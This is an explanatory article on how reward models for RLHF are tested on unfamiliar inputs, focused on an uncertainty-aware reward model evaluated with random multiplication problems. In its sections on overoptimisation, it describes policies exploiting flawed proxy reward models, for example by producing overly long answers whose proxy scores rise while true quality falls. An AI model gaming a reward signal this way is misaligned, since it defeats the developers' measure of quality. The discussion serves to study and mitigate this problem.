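# Testing reward models with random arithmetic: what synthetic out-of-distribution prompts show about generalisation

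## What is a reward model, and why test it on unfamiliar inputs?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. People cannot assess every answer that a large language model produces during training, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to guide the rest of the training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

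A reward model's scores are useful only if they stay accurate on answers that no person has judged. When those answers resemble the judged ones, researchers can easily check accuracy by holding back some of the judged data and comparing the model's scores with people's judgements. Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is harder to check because researchers first have to find such inputs. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used multiplication problems with randomly generated numbers as unfamiliar inputs for a model of human preferences.

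### From preferences to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and a final layer converts that list into probabilities for the next word. Developers replace this final layer with a value head, a small layer that converts the hidden state into a single number. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did this with Pythia, an open family of language models. Their largest reward model kept 1.3 billion of the original 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of what a reward model can use to distinguish good answers from bad ones therefore comes from the underlying language model, which was trained well before any preference data was introduced.

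The usual training material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a mark on the one that an annotator preferred. The link between marks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, that the annotator prefers A. Equal scores give 50%. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's recorded choice, as described in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B, so a surprising label changes the parameters more than an expected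 one.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also imply a 73% preference, and a score of 2 means nothing without the scores of other responses. Researchers who want to compare reward models therefore have to set the zero point themselves, for instance by shifting each model's scores so that the starting policy's responses average zero.

Attribute ratings can avoid this problem. Annotators rate a single response on several scales, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and the value head learns to predict each rating. A weighted sum then combines the predictions into one score. Lou and colleagues trained their model this way on HelpSteer 2, a public set of rated responses. The ratings tie the scores to a fixed scale and let developers separate helpfulness from qualities that annotators easily confuse with it, especially length.

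### What happens when a policy chases the score

Developers use a finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. This leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

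The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as the policies become more different. For best-of-n selection, researchers use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for the best of 16 responses and about 5.2 for the best of 512.

Both methods search for responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A wider search finds more of the odd responses that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate this with answer length. If the longer answer is always the better one in the training data, a reward model fitted to those data will give higher scores to longer answers. Optimisation will then make answers longer than any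 in the data, to the point where more words no longer help. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Their own experiment measured the effect at scale. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. Its score counted as the truth, the "gold" reward, and it labelled 100,000 pairs, most of which went to train smaller proxy reward models. As the policy optimised against a proxy, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This pattern is overoptimisation. For best-of-n selection the gold score followed the curve

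R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The peak lies at d = α/2β, and any optimisation beyond it makes the answers worse. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so lost less.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses that had drifted out of the proxy's training distribution. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, optimisation would raise the gold score less than the proxy score but would never lower it. The fall therefore rules out that kind of noise as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out others, such as less well-behaved noise.

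Later work has tied the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) considers a policy with M comparisons to learn from and a KL budget of K. It proves that, in an idealised setting, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. The log M limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields only average quality in expectation. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of the 2M, and the expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

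They then ran experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With noiseless labels, the predicted form accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward as the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so it is less certain exactly how the reward grows with M than that it grows slowly. Under the predicted form, a 500-fold increase in comparisons multiplies the term that governs the gain by only 1.4. The theory also assumes that the quality of one response is no guide to the quality of another. Real reward models do generalise between responses, and testing them on unfamiliar inputs is an attempt to measure how far.

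A gold model can also make errors, and experiments that use one to judge answers treat those errors as truth. Yu, Wu and Block avoided this problem in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) by using questions with known correct answers. A 3-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 512 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and a reward model picked one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

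They also tried penalising unfamiliar responses. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary responses, and used its error on a new response as a measure of unfamiliarity. With that error subtracted from the reward model's score, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 candidates was 81.1%. This supports the view that unfamiliar responses cause the problem, but picking the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model's score gave 80.3%, so much of the benefit may come from a preference for ordinary, correctly formatted answers. All the reward models in the experiment were also small, and a stronger one might stay reliable with more candidates.

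### Unfamiliar relative to what?

An input is out of distribution (OOD) for a model if it is unlikely under the distribution the model was trained on. A reward model has at least two sets of training data, so the term is only clear if we say which set we mean. The underlying language model first learned from a very large, general collection of text, called the pre-training data. The reward model then learned from a much smaller set of preference pairs or ratings. An input that is common in the pre-training data can still be unlike anything in the preference data.

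LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model trained on English summaries and tested it on the same kind of material in French, Spanish and German. The model lost accuracy, but the effect resembled that of corrupting about 15% of the words in an English text, which is mild compared with the heavier corruption they also tried. They conjecture that pre-training on many languages had already brought the translations close to the English originals in the model's internal representation. If so, the translated texts were out-of-distribution for the preference data but much less so for the pre-training data.

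It also matters which part of the input has changed. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes prompt shift from response shift. Prompt shift is a change in the questions, as when developers train a reward model on prompts from one field and then use it to label answers in another. Response shift is a change in the answers to the same kind of question, because a different language model writes them or because further training has changed the policy. Overoptimisation is a case of response shift. It can occur even on the prompts used to train the reward model, because the policy's answers drift. A reward model that handles new questions well may therefore still fail under optimisation. In the experiments of LeVine and colleagues, changed responses reduced accuracy more than changed prompts did.

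### Uncertainty from the labels and uncertainty from ignorance

If developers had a reliable warning that an input was unfamiliar to a reward model, they could discard the doubtful score or penalise the response that received it. Such a warning has to distinguish between two sources of doubt.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the labels themselves. Annotators who compare the same pair of responses typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. Suppose six readers in ten prefer a brief summary and four prefer a thorough one. A perfect reward model would give the brief summary a 60% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4. Collecting more labels would not remove the disagreement.

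Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a reward model trained on English conversations may also output 60% when comparing two poems in Welsh. Welsh readers might almost all prefer the same poem, and a few thousand labelled examples could change that figure substantially. The two cases produce the same output but need different remedies. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources of uncertainty are hard to tell apart in practice, and they treat a high value of either as a reason to distrust the score.

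The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) paper addresses aleatoric uncertainty through the value head, which gives a mean and a spread for each attribute instead of a single number. It addresses epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models that all score the same input. In a typical recipe, Coste and colleagues train five models with identical data and settings but different random seeds, which change the value heads' starting values and the order of the examples. *RewardUQ* includes a version that needs less compute because it trains only a set of heads on one shared language model.

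The measure used here is ensemble disagreement, which is how much the members' scores differ. If three members score a response at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.2. Scores of −1, 1 and 3 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. Plentiful training data pull the members towards similar scores, but where data are absent, random differences in initialisation and data order have more influence and the scores can spread out.

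Disagreement also has weaknesses as a signal. Ensemble members trained from the same language model on the same preference pairs can make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong score. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so two models can rank every pair identically and still differ by a constant, which would look like disagreement. The head ensemble in *RewardUQ* counters this by adding a training term that keeps each pair's scores centred near zero.

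### Why researchers generate unfamiliar inputs

To check that a measure of uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, a researcher needs inputs known to be unfamiliar. Developers do not always release the preference data used to train a reward model, so LeVine and colleagues decided against any method that measures distance from the training set.

The pre-training data pose a bigger obstacle. They are vast, and developers usually do not disclose what went into them. Even with full access, checking that a particular sentence is absent would not rule out similar ones. It is therefore hard to be sure that the language model was never trained on a given subject.

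So researchers use substitutes. LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words to control the size of the shift, and they disclaimed any resemblance to real-world shifts. Yu and colleagues used the policy's ordinary responses in place of the reward model's training data and measured departures from them. Lou and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what kind of data was OOD for their model. They chose arithmetic because language models were known to be poor at it, and random numbers because any particular sum was unlikely to have appeared in the training text.

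## What did the multiplication test do, and what did it find?

The multiplication test compared a reward model's uncertainty on two small groups of prompts and responses, one taken from the rated responses in its training data and the other made up of multiplication problems with their answers. Lou and colleagues (October 2024, revised February 2025) tested their Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) and URME, an ensemble of three such models. Uncertainty was much higher on the arithmetic. In separate experiments, they used ordinary prompts to test whether low uncertainty goes with accurate scores.

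### How URM scores a response

URM inherits most of its network from an existing reward model. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model by fitting Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The Hugging Face page for *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, a downloadable version of URM, lists that reward model as its base. Lou and colleagues gave it a new value head and trained the whole network for one pass through HelpSteer 2, in which each response has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

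For each attribute i, the new value head outputs two numbers: a mean μᵢ and σᵢ, the logarithm of a standard deviation. These define a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on μᵢ with standard deviation e^σᵢ. The head outputs the logarithm because a network's raw output can be any number, while a standard deviation has to be positive. For example, σᵢ = 0 gives a standard deviation of 1, and σᵢ = −1 gives about 0.37.

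The training method is maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network until the recorded ratings are as probable as possible under its distributions. For a prompt x and a response y with ratings R₁ to R₅, the loss is

L = −[log P(R₁ | x, y) + … + log P(R₅ | x, y)].

Adding the five terms treats the attributes as independent of one another once the prompt and response are given. For a normal distribution each term equals, apart from a constant,

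σᵢ + (Rᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2e^(2σᵢ)).

Suppose the annotator's rating is 3 and the predicted mean is 2. The loss term is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, but 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.37, because the prediction is both wrong and confident. If the predicted mean were exactly 3, the two values would be 0 and −1, and the narrower distribution would do better. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the predicted standard deviation matches the typical size of the error on similar responses. Where annotators disagree about a kind of response, the errors stay large and the distribution stays wide, so the head learns to represent aleatoric uncertainty. No ratings have constrained the width on text unlike anything in HelpSteer 2, so the head's output there is an extrapolation.

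Ratings were necessary because the Bradley–Terry loss can't train the head to produce a useful spread. Lou and colleagues argue this by supposing that training samples each score from its distribution. They then calculate that the average gradient with respect to the spread, σ, is zero, so σ never changes. This calculation is mistaken because the random draw that multiplies the gradient also enters the sampled score, so the product doesn't average to zero. The Bradley–Terry loss is a convex function of the score difference, so noise in the scores raises the loss on average, and training would push σ towards zero. Their conclusion still holds, because a spread that shrinks regardless of the labels doesn't estimate how much people disagree.

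Lou and colleagues found the same shrinkage in a second version of URM, which samples a score for each attribute and minimises the squared difference from the annotator's rating. The average of that loss is (μᵢ − Rᵢ)² + e^(2σᵢ), so training pushes the spread towards zero, and in practice the spread fell to around 0.01. This regression version ranked preference pairs better, and it is the one on Hugging Face. For the experiments on uncertainty, including the multiplication test, they used the maximum-likelihood version. That choice is a little odd for a test of unfamiliarity, because they suggest that the small spread left in the regression version reflects the model's familiarity with an input, whereas the maximum-likelihood spread is meant to reflect variation in the ratings.

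A gating layer turns the five means into a single reward. It is a small network that takes the hidden state and outputs a weight for each attribute, so the weights can differ between prompts. They trained it on the preference pairs that Liu and Zeng's team had collected, with the rest of the model frozen.

### Two measures for an ensemble of three

The three members of URME start from the same base model and learn from the same ratings, but with different random seeds. Lou and colleagues compute two quantities from the three members.

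The reward gap is the largest difference between the rewards that any two members give to the same response:

u₁(x, y) = max over i, j of [r⁽ⁱ⁾(x, y) − r⁽ʲ⁾(x, y)].

The covariance norm ignores the rewards and uses the widths of the distributions. Each member has a covariance matrix Σ, which here contains only the five attribute variances (the squared standard deviations) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The size of such a matrix, its Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The measure takes the largest size in the ensemble:

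u₂(x, y) = max over i of ‖Σ⁽ⁱ⁾(x, y)‖.

The figures in the following table are invented. They describe three members scoring one response, with only two attributes to keep the sums short.

| Member | Reward | Variance, helpfulness | Variance, correctness | Covariance norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The reward gap is 3.0 − 1.4 = 1.6. Member A's reward could be anything between 1.4 and 3.0 without changing the gap. Member C's norm is √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3, the largest of the three, so this is the covariance norm of the ensemble.

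Only the reward gap measures ensemble disagreement. If all three members gave a reward of 2.1 and kept their variances, the gap would fall to zero but the covariance norm would still be 1.3. Lou and colleagues took the covariance norm from reinforcement learning, where researchers had proposed it as a measure of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In URME it is the width of the widest distribution that any single member predicts, so one URM could supply the same kind of number.

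### The items

In an appendix, Lou and colleagues print three arithmetic items:

- 21343 * 39414 =? with the response 841213002
- 233 * 6124 =? with the response 1426892
- 713 * 4104 =? with the response 2926152

They call these simulated OOD data. Their reasons for the choice are that language models are poor at arithmetic and that randomly generated numbers are unlikely to be in the training text, but they offer no measurement to support either.

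Three examples from HelpSteer 2 served as a comparison. In the first, a user building a plugin for a programming tool asks for Java code and says the requirements will follow one at a time, and the response invites the first requirement. In the second, a long conversation, a 31-year-old man who has lost his job wants harsh motivation from a substitute father. He asks where he will be in five years if nothing changes, and the response gives a bleak forecast. The third is an exchange about Android apps that ends with a question about whether an app that suddenly closes has a crash bug.

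The two groups differ in much more than subject. The HelpSteer 2 responses are written in sentences, and two of the three prompts include several earlier turns of conversation. The arithmetic prompts contain no words, and each response is a bare number. The "in-distribution" examples also come from the training set, so the comparison includes no ordinary conversation that was new to URM. Lou and colleagues chose HelpSteer 2 examples with "consistent scores", presumably meaning ones the annotators agreed on. A head trained to predict variation in ratings should give such examples narrow distributions whether or not they were in the training set.

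The group labels also refer to different training data. The HelpSteer 2 examples are in distribution relative to the ratings used to train URM, while the argument about random numbers concerns the much larger body of text used to train the underlying language model.

All three printed products are correct. For example, 233 × 6,000 is 1,398,000 and 233 × 124 is 28,892, which add up to 1,426,892. URM was therefore scoring a correct answer each time, and a reward model able to check the answers should have given high marks for correctness. In the diagram that introduces URME, by contrast, the response is incorrect. One member rightly gives it a small negative reward, but the large differences among the members indicate that none of them is reliable. Lou and colleagues did not pair the multiplication problems with wrong answers, and they report no accuracy on arithmetic.

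### What happened to the uncertainty

A single URM predicted much wider distributions for the attributes on the arithmetic than on the HelpSteer 2 examples. Lou and colleagues averaged the means and variances within each group and plotted the resulting curves. They describe the arithmetic curves as much closer to uniform, meaning that the model spread its probability across the possible ratings instead of concentrating it around one. They think URM was close to guessing because it lacked the knowledge to evaluate the answers, and that developers could use the variance to identify and discard OOD data.

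Both ensemble measures also rose on the arithmetic. The three members' rewards were further apart, and the largest covariance norm was higher. A plot of the members' attribute distributions also showed larger discrepancies between members on the arithmetic than on the HelpSteer 2 examples. Lou and colleagues conclude that the members diverge when they lack the relevant knowledge.

The rise in the reward gap is the more informative ensemble result. The covariance norm depends on the same predicted variances as the single-model result, so it was likely to rise when they did. The reward gap could have stayed small, because three ensemble members with wide distributions can still have almost identical means.

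It is hard to judge how general the pattern is because the evidence is thin. The appendix has three items for each group and no mention of others, so the averages may be based on only six prompts. Lou and colleagues call the difference in variance significant but do not describe a statistical test. Even with so few items, a difference this large is enough to show that URM and URME respond differently to these two kinds of text. Possible causes include lack of knowledge and the unusual format of the arithmetic.

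### Does low uncertainty go with correct judgements?

A measure of uncertainty is useful if scores with high uncertainty are wrong more often than the rest. Testing this requires labelled examples, so Lou and colleagues used 2,000 prompts held out from the preference data, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model was correct on a pair if it gave the chosen response the higher reward. They removed every prompt for which either response's uncertainty was above a threshold, then calculated accuracy on the rest. The uncertainty was the reward gap for URME and the sum of the attribute variances for a single URM.

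In an invented example, a reward model judges 100 pairs and gets 90 right. Removing 20 pairs at random would on average remove 2 of the 10 errors and leave accuracy at 90%. With a useful measure of uncertainty, the 20 most uncertain pairs might contain 6 of the errors. Removing those pairs would leave 76 correct judgements out of 80, which raises accuracy to 95%. It would also discard 14 correct judgements.

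Lou and colleagues found that predictions with low uncertainty were more reliable, for both URM and URME. This filtering test provides much more direct evidence than the multiplication test because it connects uncertainty with errors. But its prompts came from the same collection that had trained the gating layer, so they involved little or no distribution shift. The multiplication test used unusual inputs but did not measure accuracy, so neither test establishes that uncertainty identifies wrong scores on unfamiliar inputs.

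### Had the base model already trained on the held-out pairs?

The 2,000 prompts in the filtering test were held out only from the last stage of training. They came from 4,000 examples of preference data that Lou and colleagues set aside while training the gating layer. The team used accuracy on those examples to decide which saved version of the model to keep. However, Liu and colleagues had earlier trained the base model for two passes over the full collection of about 80,000 pairs. Unless the two teams used different versions of the collection, the base model had already been trained twice on every held-out pair, including the label marking the better response.

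Prior exposure inflates accuracy because URM inherited hidden states already adjusted to separate these chosen responses from these rejected ones. Its effect on the filtering result is less clear. If a network has trained on a pair and still ranks it wrongly, the pair is probably ambiguous or mislabelled, so high uncertainty in this test may largely mark noisy labels. Detecting those would be useful, but label noise is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and an ensemble is meant to detect epistemic uncertainty.

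Lou and colleagues knew of a closely related overlap. The maximum-likelihood URM ranked pairs no better than its base model on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They attributed this to the base model's earlier training on HelpSteer 2, which supplied 7,221 of the pairs in the collection. When they started from a different reward model that had not trained on HelpSteer 2, every version of URM improved on that model.

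What counts as "correct" in the filtering test also depends on how Liu and colleagues assembled the collection. About 73% of the pairs took their labels from ArmoRM, another reward model, which scored five responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Human annotators labelled about 17% of the pairs, and GPT-4 labelled the rest. If the held-out prompts were a random sample, accuracy in the filtering test mostly measured agreement with ArmoRM on the pairs with the widest gap in ArmoRM's scores. Some of the human-labelled pairs were also easy, because Liu's team kept only the adversarial safety pairs that an earlier version of their own reward model had ranked correctly.

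There is a separate contamination problem with RewardBench, where the regression version of URM scored 92.9 and its base model 92.5. After releasing their data, Liu and colleagues learned that 5,402 of its prompts matched prompts in the benchmark. Lou and colleagues respond that the gating layer is optional, and that URM scores nearly as well without it (an average of 92.6 over the four categories). Leaving out the layer doesn't remove the overlap, because the base model had trained on the same prompts. But the overlap seems to have had little effect on scores, since the base model's score rose to 93.1 when Liu and colleagues retrained it on a cleaned collection of 77,000 pairs.

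### Selecting and training with the scores

The remaining experiments tested whether URM and URME help a policy give better answers. The first version of the paper used only best-of-n selection, because Lou and colleagues lacked the computing resources for other methods. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, up to 64 times each. The reward model picked one answer per question, and GPT-4 compared it with a reference answer from an older OpenAI model.

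| Answers to choose from | Win rate with URM | Win rate with URME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| 8 | 83.1% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| 32 | 83.9% | 86.6% |
| 64 | 85.3% | 86.4% |

URME did better than URM at every size above one. With 805 questions, each win rate has a standard error of a little over one percentage point, so the ensemble's lead of 1.1 points at 64 answers could be chance. The steady pattern across sizes makes a real advantage more likely. But URME chose the answer with the highest average reward, without using the reward gap or the covariance norm, so the result isn't evidence about uncertainty. Averaging three noisy scores can improve a choice even when the differences between them are ignored.

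The February 2025 revision added two methods that change the policy itself, PPO and iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs to make the preferred response more likely, and the iterative version repeats this with newly generated and labelled responses. A language model compared each trained policy's answers with those of the policy before this training, scoring both from 1 to 5 on understanding of the user's intent, helpfulness, language quality and safety. Lou and colleagues ran every comparison twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and averaged the scores, because language models acting as judges can favour an answer for its position.

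According to the Hugging Face summary of the alignment results, rewards with low uncertainty are more reliable and lead to better alignment. Alignment experiments are more relevant to unfamiliar inputs than the filtering test is, because the policy's answers drift during training.

Discarding or reducing uncertain rewards may improve the final policy by catching some answers that the reward model overrates. It may also help simply by weakening the reward, so the policy moves less. A run that discarded or reduced the same number of randomly chosen rewards would help separate the two explanations.

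## Why multiplication, and can a reward model check it?

Multiplication problems are easy to generate, a program can mark them exactly, and a tester can make them as hard as necessary. Lou and colleagues, however, chose them because language models do badly at arithmetic. Small models that have to answer immediately still do, but large models do better, and models that can write out their working or use a calculator do better still. A reward model also judges a given answer instead of working one out, and a model may be able to do one of these tasks but not the other.

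### What multiplication offers a tester

There are 900 three-digit numbers and 9,000 four-digit numbers, which makes 8.1 million problems of the same form as 713 × 4104. Pairs of five-digit numbers make another 8.1 billion. So a tester can draw a new set for every experiment.

Each multiplication problem has one right answer, which a program can compute, so there is no doubt about which answers are correct. For ordinary responses, a reward model's score may be right even when it conflicts with an annotator's label. People could still disagree about whether a bare number is a helpful reply to a multiplication problem.

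Wrong answers to multiplication problems are just as easy to produce, whereas in ordinary prose they take a lot of work. For *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) wanted pairs of answers to general questions, one with a subtle factual error. They prompted GPT-4o to insert the errors and had people check both versions, after which fewer than 200 of the 519 prompts remained. With multiplication, a tester can change a digit and know exactly the error's size and location.

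The tester can also adjust the difficulty, most simply by using longer numbers. Another way is to vary the carries, the amounts that one column of a long multiplication passes on to the next. For example, 40 × 22 = 880 needs no carries, while 99 × 55 = 5445 needs them in three columns. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small language models 16,991 multiplication problems and found that accuracy fell as the number of carries rose, even among numbers of the same length, except for the longest products, where too few problems were free of carries for a comparison. A tester can therefore use carries to make a problem harder without making it look different.

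### Why long multiplication is hard in one pass

A language model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens. It produces each token by running its network once, through a fixed number of layers. If it has to answer immediately, it must do any working inside those layers.

Long multiplication needs a lot of working. Every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other, so 713 × 4104 involves 12 small products. Let a₀, a₁ and so on be the digits of the first number, counted from the right, and b₀, b₁ and so on those of the second. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the calculation for column k as

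sₖ = sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k,

digit = last digit of (sₖ + carry from column k − 1),

carry = (sₖ + carry from column k − 1) / 10, rounded down.

For 713 × 4104 the columns are:

| Column | Small products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3×4 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Tens | 3×0 + 1×4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 3×1 + 1×0 + 7×4 | 31 | 0 | 31 | 1 |
| Thousands | 3×4 + 1×1 + 7×0 | 13 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
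| Ten thousands | 1×4 + 7×1 | 11 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | 7×4 | 28 | 1 | 29 | 9 |
| Millions | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 2926152. The units digit depends on one small product. The middle columns combine the most products and also depend on the carries from every column to their right.

The order in which the digits are written makes this worse. People work from right to left, but a language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on the rest of the calculation. For example, the square of 316 is 99,856 and the square of 317 is 100,489, so adding one to 316 changes the first digit of its square from 9 to 1.

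Tokenisation adds another complication. According to Bolton and colleagues, Llama 3 treats a number of up to three digits as a single token, while the Qwen models use one token per digit. Llama 3 therefore has to recover the three digits of 713 from one token, and 4104 needs at least two tokens. Using one token per digit is not enough to make a model multiply accurately. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, also does this and got only 28.8% of the products right.

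How hard a digit is to compute in theory poorly predicts whether models get it right. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) showed three open models two correct examples, then asked them for products without intermediate steps. They repeated each problem many times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured the probability the model gave the correct digit. Averaged over ten products of two five-digit numbers, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the correct first digit a probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral gave them 0.99 and 0.22.

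Gambardella and colleagues suspect that the models round the numbers before multiplying. In their main example, 592 × 392 = 232,064, rounding gives 600 × 400 = 240,000, which has the right first digit. The failure on the last digit is stranger, because that digit depends only on 2 × 2. On this problem, the models' most common output in place of the last digit was an end-of-text marker, so at least part of the failure came from getting the length of the answer wrong.

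An older explanation for arithmetic failures is that small errors compound. If a calculation takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole calculation is right about 67% of the time. Gambardella and colleagues credit *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues, with a formal proof of this view. But they don't think it fully explains errors in the last digit, which doesn't depend on the earlier digits. When they supplied the correct earlier digits, the 13-billion-parameter model's probability for the right last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43. They infer that the network's internal state differs after correct and incorrect digits. If that is right, a reward model built on such a network may have some signal of correctness, even if the network can't produce the product itself.

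To study how networks learn multiplication, Bai and colleagues trained very small ones on products of two four-digit numbers, with the answers written from right to left. Two-layer and 12-layer networks trained only on problems and answers both got fewer than 1% right. The same two-layer network reached 100% when its training examples at first included the written steps, which the researchers then removed a few at a time. The network was therefore large enough to multiply, but ordinary training had failed to find the solution. With ordinary training, it learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost digit early and the third from the right later, but never learned the four in the middle.

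Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the distance between digits that have to interact. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this account, arguing that text creates the distance by putting the digits in a single line. If the small products are laid out in a grid instead, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. On either account, multiplication doesn't require a large network, but a reward model like URM still faces the difficulty because it reads prompts and responses as a line of tokens.

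### How well do language models multiply now?

Small models still multiply badly without written working. Of the five that Bolton and colleagues tested, the most accurate was the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, at 60.8%, and the least accurate was the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, at 25%. These figures overstate how well the models multiply larger numbers, because in more than half of the problems neither number had more than two digits. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averaged 56.4% but got only 26.5% of the products of two three-digit numbers right. Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy fell from 40% on pairs of two-digit numbers to 0.8% on three-digit by four-digit problems, such as 713 × 4104.

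Larger models can multiply larger numbers without written reasoning, but only up to a point. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reports that most models score above 90% on three-digit multiplication without written reasoning, but even the leading models still can't do five-digit multiplication this way.

Writing out the working changes the task because each result the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) splits long multiplication into single-digit products, additions of one carry, and simple operations that pick out or attach a digit, none of which is hard. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of how such models work, reports a small demonstration in which a model got one of three products right when asked directly and all three when the prompt listed the necessary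 skills and included a worked example.

A model may need training before it uses written steps reliably. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), models quickly learned to multiply when every training example included the steps. When only 10% or 25% of the examples did, accuracy stayed near zero when the model always chose its most probable next token. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%. The models could already write out the steps, but they rarely did so until training rewarded correct answers.

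Each written step can still go wrong, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also notes. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) includes an example from Qwen3-8B, a model about the size of URM. Asked to work out 62 × 79 step by step, it correctly found 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. After further reinforcement learning, it got the sum right. A calculator avoids such errors. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial systems often pass larger calculations to a tool, so a correct product from one of them may not show that the language model can multiply.

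For URM, the premise is probably sound, because it is a fairly small model and gives its score without writing out any working. One of the three multiplication items used two five-digit numbers, which much larger models get wrong when they answer in one pass. The other two were three-digit by four-digit problems, which small models usually get wrong. But this evidence is all about producing an answer, and URM only had to read an answer it was given.

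### Judging a product is not the same as computing it

A reward model with a value head scores a finished response in one pass. In some ways this is easier than writing the answer, because the model doesn't have to generate the first digit before the others. All of them are already in the text. It can also reject an answer that fails a single check. For instance, 2926153 can't be the product of two numbers ending in 3 and 4, because 3 × 4 ends in 2. Confirming an answer takes more work, because every column has to be correct.

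Judging is harder in other ways. The network can't write out intermediate steps, and its training may never have required any. Few preference labels for ordinary conversation are likely to depend on whether the fourth digit of a long number is right, so a reward model can fit those labels well without learning to check multiplication.

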